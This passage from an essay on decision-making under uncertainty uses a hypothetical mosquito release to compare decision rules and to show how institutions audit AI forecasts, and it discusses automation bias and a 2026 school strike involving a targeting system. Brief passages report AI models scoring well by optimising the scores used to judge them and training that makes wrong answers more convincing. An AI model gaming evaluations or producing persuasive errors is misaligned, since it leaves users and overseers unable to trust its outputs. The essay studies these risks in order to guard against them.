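These make 27 combinations. Suppose an option is acceptable if its expected value is above zero, and suppose that if the governments wait, they release the mosquitoes unless the trial finds a problem. Then releasing now is acceptable in 18 combinations, and waiting is acceptable in 22.

Waiting fails only when the trial misses at least a quarter of harmful cases and the risk or the loss is also high. If the trial caught 90% of harmful cases, waiting would be acceptable at all nine combinations of risk and loss. This analysis gives the governments a target for the trial's design, which none of the earlier rules did.

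The results depend on what counts as acceptable. Never releasing scores exactly zero in all 27 combinations, so it passes in all of them only if a score of zero is acceptable. Counting futures can also reintroduce probabilities that nobody has defended. Someone who prefers waiting because 22 is more than 18 has given every combination equal weight, and could change the totals by adding more pessimistic or optimistic ones.

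### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, measures how wrong an estimate can be before an option stops meeting a requirement. The governments start from their best estimate, 0.5%, and consider a steadily wider range of risks around it. An option's robustness is the size of the widest range in which it always meets the requirement:

robustness = largest h for which the lowest value within distance h of the estimate meets the requirement

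If the governments require an expected value of at least 20, releasing now meets the requirement up to a risk of about 1.6%, roughly three times the estimate. Waiting meets it up to about 67%, so it is much more robust. But if they require 65, releasing now meets the requirement up to about 0.7%, and waiting never does. Releasing now becomes the preferred option once the requirement exceeds about 59.5.

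The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised the theory because it is presented as a way to handle severe uncertainty but relies on a best estimate that may be badly wrong. The analysis tests values progressively further from that estimate and stops when the option first fails, so it ignores how the option performs beyond that point. He describes the method as maximin applied only near a guess.

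Suppose one flood barrier works at every level of rainfall except between 10% and 12% above the best estimate. Another works up to 20% above the estimate and fails in all heavier rain. Info-gap theory ranks the second barrier higher, although the first works across much more of the possible range of rainfall.

The criticism is serious for the mosquito release, because the governments can't verify the best estimate. The three AI forecasts differ by a factor of ten, so it is little reassurance that an option can tolerate a threefold error. The calculation is still useful for testing how sensitive a decision is to modest errors.

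### Matching confidence to the stakes

Expected value and both maximin rules give the same answer when every payoff is multiplied by the same number. Bradley and colleagues compare building a nuclear plant near a town with boarding a bus without a ticket, each of which has a small, imprecisely known chance of a bad outcome. If the plant's benefits and losses are all 100,000 times larger than those of the bus ride, these rules treat the two decisions identically, though it seems reasonable to be more careful about the plant.

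Brian Hill proposed a rule in 2013 that allows for this difference. The decision-maker has several nested sets of probabilities instead of one. A narrow set contains the best estimates, and wider sets add less plausible values. The wider the set, the more confident the decision-maker can be that it contains the true probability. Higher stakes require more confidence, and therefore a wider set. The decision-maker can then apply a rule such as maximin expected value to the chosen set.

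Suppose, for illustration, that ecologists gave these ranges for the risk from the release:

| Confidence | Range for the risk | Lowest value of releasing now | Lowest value of waiting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% only | 74.5 | 59.7 | Release now |
| Medium | 0.5–1.5% | 23.5 | 59.1 | Wait |
| High | 0.5–5% | −155 | 57 | Wait |

The governments would need high confidence before an irreversible release across several countries, so they would wait. Low confidence might be enough for an experiment in a sealed greenhouse, where every payoff is 10,000 times smaller, and they could go ahead at once.

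Hill's rule gives the IPCC's confidence scale a role in decisions. Other theories also give more weight to probabilities with better support, but most require a numerical measure of how much better the support is. Hill's rule requires only a ranking of confidence levels, which the IPCC's scale provides.

Bradley and colleagues use climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to illustrate the link. In its fifth assessment, the IPCC found with medium confidence that a sensitivity above 6°C was very unlikely, meaning a chance of 0–10%. The IPCC didn't give a range for high confidence, but in an illustrative model that fits its published findings, the range would widen to 0–20%.

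Suppose a city could spend 15 points on a defence that would save 100 points if sensitivity were above 6°C. The highest expected loss without the defence is 10 points in the medium-confidence range and 20 points in the high-confidence range, so the city would build the defence only if it used the high-confidence range. A report that gives only the medium-confidence range therefore omits the number a cautious city needs. For this reason, Bradley and colleagues recommend that the IPCC report some findings at more than one confidence level. The governments could ask ecologists and AI forecasters to do the same for the mosquito release.

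They also divide the work between scientists and decision-makers. Scientists judge from the evidence how much confidence each range deserves. Decision-makers judge how bad each outcome would be and how much confidence a given stake requires, which are questions of value. For the mosquito release, the governments should answer those questions after consulting the people who live with malaria and those who would bear any ecological harm. A company that sells forecasts should not answer them by choosing which range to publish. Maximin expected value blurs this division, since a wide range may reflect either weak evidence or the caution of the person who chose it.

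The rule's main weakness is that there is no standard scale for confidence, so one group's "high" may be another's "medium". Bradley and colleagues accept that creating one would be a major challenge. IPCC findings also leave much of the nested structure undefined, so someone has to supply the rest. A critic has recommended that the IPCC not adopt a related proposal, which Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) defend in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*.

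A minister who sees the table above before choosing a confidence level can get the decision they want by calling the stakes low. The governments should therefore agree on the level before they ask for the forecasts.

### Where the rules agree and where they part

| Rule | Answer for the mosquito release | What the governments need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 0.5% | Release now | One probability and numerical payoffs |
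| Expected value at 1.45% | Wait | The same, plus the chance and consequences of a flawed analysis |
| Maximin | Wait or never release | A ranking of the possible outcomes |
| Maximin expected value | Wait | A range of probabilities and numerical payoffs |
| Minimax regret | Wait | Numerical payoffs and a full list of options |
| Weak precautionary principle | No answer | Whether the threat is serious or irreversible |
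| Strong precautionary principle | No release without proof of safety; no permitted option if it also covers malaria deaths | Who must prove safety, and to what standard |
| Steel's proportionality | Wait, with a limit of 1,000 points | Which harms trigger precaution, and what each precaution costs |
| Robust decision making | Wait, ideally with a trial that catches 90% of harmful cases | A model, a range of futures and a standard for acceptable results |
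| Info-gap theory | Wait if the requirement is below about 59.5; otherwise release now | A best estimate and a required result |
| Confidence-based rule | Wait, because the stakes are high | Ranges at several confidence levels, and the level that the stakes require |

Most of the rules favour waiting, but this is weak evidence that waiting is right in general, because the agreement depends on the payoffs in this case. If the governments could only release now or never release, the rules would disagree. Expected value would favour releasing now at either 0.5% or 1.45%, whereas maximin, maximin expected value and minimax regret would all favour never releasing. Adding the trial resolves most of this conflict, so people who differ on how cautious to be can still agree on what to do. The trial keeps 60 of the 100 points if the release is safe and avoids the loss of 5,000 if it isn't.

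Changing a single payoff can make the rules disagree. Suppose the trial took so long that a safe release afterwards would be worth 10 points instead of 60. At a risk of 1.45%, releasing now would have an expected value of 26.1 and waiting 9.9, so expected value would favour releasing now. Minimax regret and maximin expected value would still favour waiting.

In another case, the 60 points are restored, but some mosquitoes would escape from the trial, causing a loss of 150 points if the genetic change is harmful. Maximin would favour never releasing, because −150 is worse than 0. Minimax regret would also favour never releasing, because its largest regret would be 100, compared with 150 for waiting. Expected value with a 1.45% probability of harm would still favour waiting, at about 57 points, and so would maximin expected value, at 49.5.

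In this last case, the governments' answer depends on whether they use the forecasts at all, but they don't need to trust them very far. Even with the escape, waiting is better on average than never releasing unless the risk of severe harm is above about 29%, nearly six times the highest of the three forecasts.

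## How an institution could audit a forecast before acting

Most of the decision rules need a probability or a range, so the governments must decide how far to rely on the AI forecasts. Other institutions routinely make this kind of judgement. Weather services test new models before using them, banks validate their models, and humanitarian agencies spend money when a forecast crosses a pre-agreed threshold.

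### Weather services

Each weather service decides for itself when a new model is good enough to use. It can run the model alongside the old one for months and score both every day. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is the UN agency that coordinates these services. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) describes an October workshop where more than 200 experts discussed how to test AI models before they enter daily use.

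One concern was that many AI models learn by optimising the same scores that services later use to judge them. Some scores favour forecasts that are too smooth, and others lead a model to predict too much rain, so a model can do well on a test because of a fault it learned by optimising the score. The researchers planned to compare AI and physics-based models on a shared global dataset, and to keep training data out of the tests. They would assess physical consistency, extremes and tropical cyclones as well as ordinary scores, and focus more on neglected regions such as Africa. WMO intended the results to support future verification standards.

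AI forecasters have the same problem if their developers train them on the Brier score. A buyer should also test them with a score that was not used in training.

The main evidence that weather services' checks work is that outcomes arrive every day, so a poor model soon shows its faults.

### Banks

US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on models, known as SR 11-7, in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to validate a model, generally before they first use it. Validators check whether the design makes sense and compare the model's outputs with real outcomes. The bank then keeps monitoring the model, because markets and customers change.

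The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to force changes, not just raise concerns.

However, the guidance isn't enforceable, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, so it wouldn't cover an AI forecaster built on language models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and a third agency. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of these kinds of AI.

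It is hard to measure how well validation works because a rejected model leaves no losses to count, but validation failures are easier to see. In early 2012, JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new risk model for a trading portfolio, and the reported risk fell by about half. A spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated the market's volatility. The portfolio later lost more than $6 billion. The bank's investigation found signs that the reviewers had hurried because the traders were over their risk limit and wanted the new model quickly.

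### Humanitarian agencies

The Red Cross does most of its checking before a forecast is issued. A national society writes a protocol that specifies the forecast it will use, the level that triggers action, the actions and the budget. Reviewers at the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies can reject the protocol. If they approve it, the money becomes available as soon as the forecast crosses the trigger level, so officials don't have to debate the danger while a flood approaches. Many protocols also include a rule for halting if a later forecast no longer shows the danger.

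If acting early costs C and prevents losses of L, it pays when the probability of disaster is above C/L, so that ratio sets the trigger. Spending $100,000 to prevent $400,000 of flood damage is worthwhile when the probability of a flood is above 25%, even though no flood will come three times out of four when an agency acts at exactly 25%.

The UN's World Food Programme used a similar system before floods in Bangladesh in July 2020. Pople and colleagues found that households given about $53 beforehand were 36% less likely to go a day without eating than similar households that received nothing. This is good evidence for acting early, but weaker evidence for acting on an unverified forecast, because the agencies could compare river forecasts with past floods. The action was also cheap, and a cash payment still helps a poor family if the flood never comes, whereas a mistaken mosquito release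 has no such benefit.

### A combined procedure

The following procedure combines these three systems with the IPCC's practice and a proposal from *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026). Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

| Step | What the institution does | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixes the question, the planned action and who can stop it | Red Cross protocols |
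| 2 | Chooses the decision rule and calculates the threshold before seeing a forecast | Red Cross triggers |
| 3 | Records the system, its version, its inputs and every run | Banks' model records |
| 4 | Gets forecasts from sources with different data | Banks' checks for shared data and assumptions |
| 5 | Has an independent team grade the evidence | Effective challenge and IPCC confidence ratings |
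| 6 | States the weakest link | Konrad and colleagues' minimum rule |
| 7 | Sets the points at which it will stop | Red Cross halt rules |

Konrad and colleagues argue that an institution should authorise a particular use of an AI system instead of the system in general, because a model that is good at one task can be bad at a similar one. They list six requirements for an authorised use:

- a defined domain
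- outputs that someone can check
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is responsible
- a way for affected people to appeal
- a procedure for withdrawing permission

Each requirement scores 1 if the institution meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the lowest score decides the outcome. A system that meets five of the six would average 83% but still fail.

This seems right for forecasts of rare disasters, where a good record on other questions can't make up for missing evidence. But someone has to decide what counts as meeting a requirement, and a ministry in a hurry could set that standard very low.

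### The mosquito forecast, step by step

**Step 1.** At the forecasting conference that Harvard Kennedy School reported on, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute advised researchers to start from questions that policymakers care about. The psychologist Philip Tetlock warned there that experts use phrases such as "a distinct possibility" for anything from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. "Severe, lasting ecological harm" is just as vague, so the governments define it, as suggested earlier, as the loss of a native species from an entire country for at least 50 years. They ask for a causal forecast of that loss under a fixed plan for testing, release and monitoring. They also appoint a panel of ecologists with the power to delay the release. Suppose the AI forecaster still answers 0.5% to the new question.

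**Step 2.** With the payoffs used earlier, releasing now is better on average than waiting for the trial only if the risk is below about 0.8%. The governments agree to release now only if they are highly confident that the risk is below that threshold. The forecast of 0.5% therefore has to be right to within a factor of 1.6. A forecast of 5% for an ordinary political event rarely has to be that precise.

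**Step 3.** According to the records, the statistical correction squared the odds, which lowered the forecast from 6.6% to 0.5%. The final figure would have been 0.8% if the raw forecast had been 8.2%, or if the correction had raised the odds to the power of 1.8 instead of 2. Either change would be enough to alter the decision, and nobody has tested the correction on ecological disasters.

**Step 4.** The other two AI forecasters give 1.5% and 5%. The governments then look for different data, such as unpublished field records and new laboratory crosses between mosquito species, instead of asking more systems that have read the same papers. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve similarly advises assessing risk across models as well as one at a time, since a shared assumption can make several fail together.

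**Step 5.** The independent team writes down its own estimates before seeing any of the forecasts, then grades the evidence. Using past releases alone, it would need about 370 comparable ones without severe harm to put the 95% upper limit on the risk below 0.8%, and it has none. Strong ecological evidence could substitute for these releases, such as a demonstration that every plausible route to harm is blocked, but the forecaster has not supplied it.

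Steps 3 and 4 showed that the 0.5% estimate was fragile, but good evidence could still have supported it. After step 5, the governments know that they cannot distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 0.8% using the evidence in the file, so that evidence does not support the precision the claim needs. The true risk may still be 0.5% or lower.

**Step 6.** The forecaster's answers to narrower questions show how little has to be wrong:

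| Input | Forecaster's figure | Figure that would raise the overall risk to 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the genetic change passes to another species | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of severe harm if it does | 6.2% | 12.2% |
| Chance of severe harm if it doesn't | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The last input is probably the weakest. It covers every way the release could cause harm without a transfer between species, including ways no ecologist has considered. An error of 0.3 percentage points in this input is enough to reach the threshold. The panel should state this on the first page of its report, next to the forecast.

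**Step 7.** The governments can't withdraw the mosquitoes the way a bank can withdraw a model that performs badly, so their stop points have to come before the insects leave a sealed cage and again before any release on the mainland. If the vendor replaces the model in the meantime, the governments should rerun the forecast and repeat the audit. Institutions often neglect this kind of follow-up. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the US included a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release.

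The same forecast could pass an audit for a different decision. In the earlier example of a trial from which some mosquitoes might escape, abandoning the release was better than running the trial only if the risk was above about 29%. The panel might well be highly confident that the risk is below 29%, even though it has no basis for choosing between 0.5% and 0.8%.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

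An audit is of little use if the reviewers accept whatever the system outputs. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy was 82% with right suggestions and 46% with wrong ones.

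Konrad and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment with management consultants. On a task beyond the AI's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those who didn't. They also cite research showing that training a language model on human ratings can make its wrong answers more convincing, which is a particular worry for reviewers who mainly read written explanations.

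This is a serious objection to the common safeguard of having an official sign off on the machine's recommendation, but it is less damaging to a review in which people commit to their own answer first. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to think before accepting one, for instance by giving their own answer first. Only adding an explanation was less effective. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so an institution should probably make answering first compulsory.

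The governments can also test their reviewers by secretly giving them forecasts with known errors, such as a misread study or a base rate from the wrong species, and counting how many they catch. If a team catches only 4 of 20, its approval is weak evidence that a forecast is free of such errors.

Deferring to an AI forecast is sometimes sensible, though. AI forecasters now match the best humans on questions that settle within months, so reviewers who replaced those forecasts with their own guesses would often be less accurate. In the audit, reviewers only have to judge whether the evidence supports the precision that the decision needs, and they can do that without being better forecasters than the AI.

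### Auditors who use the same models

The independent team may use language models to search the literature, check citations and draft its report, but these models may share the forecaster's blind spots. Having a person write the report doesn't guarantee independence either. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) relays a report about an intelligence analysis that a person had written using false claims from an AI model.

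Suppose there is a 10% chance that the mosquito analysis is flawed, and an independent audit would catch 80% of flaws without raising false alarms. If the analysis passes, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2%. Now suppose the auditors' model has the same blind spot as the forecaster, so both miss the same half of all flaws, and the audit catches 80% of the rest. If the analysis passes this audit, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 6%. The audit is still worth having, but a minister who quoted the 2% figure would overstate the case for the release.

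People can't trace hundreds of sources quickly without AI, so the audit team should be allowed to use it, provided the team discloses which models it used and for what, and does at least one part of the work without them. For example, a field ecologist could list possible routes to harm before anyone consults a language model. New laboratory data are even better than such a list, because no model has been trained on them.

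### Commercial secrecy

A vendor may refuse to reveal its training data, prompts or statistical correction. Banks have the same difficulty with the models they buy. The Federal Reserve accepts that banks may never see a vendor's code or data, but still advises them to understand the model's design and keep comparing its outputs with outcomes.

Konrad and colleagues go further and argue that institutions don't need a full view of a model's internals. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, relying instead on exams, supervision, results and the power to withdraw a licence. Access to a model's internals also has limits. One clinical study they cite found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internals and how well the model's output reflected it.

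The comparison with surgeons works well for forecasts whose outcomes are known soon, but a surgeon's licence is based on many similar operations. The governments have no similar releases to examine, so they depend more on seeing how the system reached its number.

However, rewording the question, removing evidence and planting false reports require no access to the code. Before they buy, the governments can write into the contract that the vendor must provide the raw forecast from every run, the correction, and notice of any change of model, with confidential inspection of anything the vendor wants to protect. If the vendor refuses, the panel should grade the missing information as missing evidence. It can still follow up the studies the forecaster found, since those are usually public.

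### When there is no time

United Nations University's *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol* recommends that people actively check AI "where speed is not critical", which leaves open what to do in the harder cases where speed is critical. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 may be one of these cases, though its causes are disputed.

US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with help from Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the civilian death toll at the school at 156, including 120 children, but other counts are higher. Maven is a targeting system, not a forecaster, and the reported mistake was about the site's current use, which US databases still listed as military.

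Most of what is known about the cause of the strike comes from unnamed officials. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The officials blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes. The regional command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag the outdated intelligence, but it didn't.

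Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later gave Maven a function that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed. This addition may mean the earlier version lacked a useful check, but it doesn't show that the software caused the strike. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor, so nobody outside it can say how much the AI contributed.

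If the reports are right, lack of time on the day was only part of the problem. A satellite image from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Because the building was a fixed site, staff could have checked it years before the war.

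The Red Cross approach is the best answer to emergencies because an institution can test the system, appoint reviewers and agree on thresholds beforehand, leaving only a short check for the day. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows a bank to use a model before validation in an urgent case, if it limits the use and watches the results more closely. That is reasonable when the bank can cap its losses. If an action is irreversible and can't wait, officials should choose a decision rule that doesn't depend on the forecast being precise, and tell the public that nobody has audited the forecast.

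The governments have time to audit the forecast before releasing the mosquitoes. If the release would save 3,000 lives a year, delaying it six weeks for an audit would lead to about 350 more deaths, a loss of 0.9 points on the scale used earlier. Releasing now when the true risk is 1.45% loses 33 points on average compared with waiting for the trial. The audit is therefore worth the delay if it has more than about a 3% chance of preventing that mistake. The governments could avoid the delay by auditing the forecast while the laboratory is still breeding the mosquitoes.
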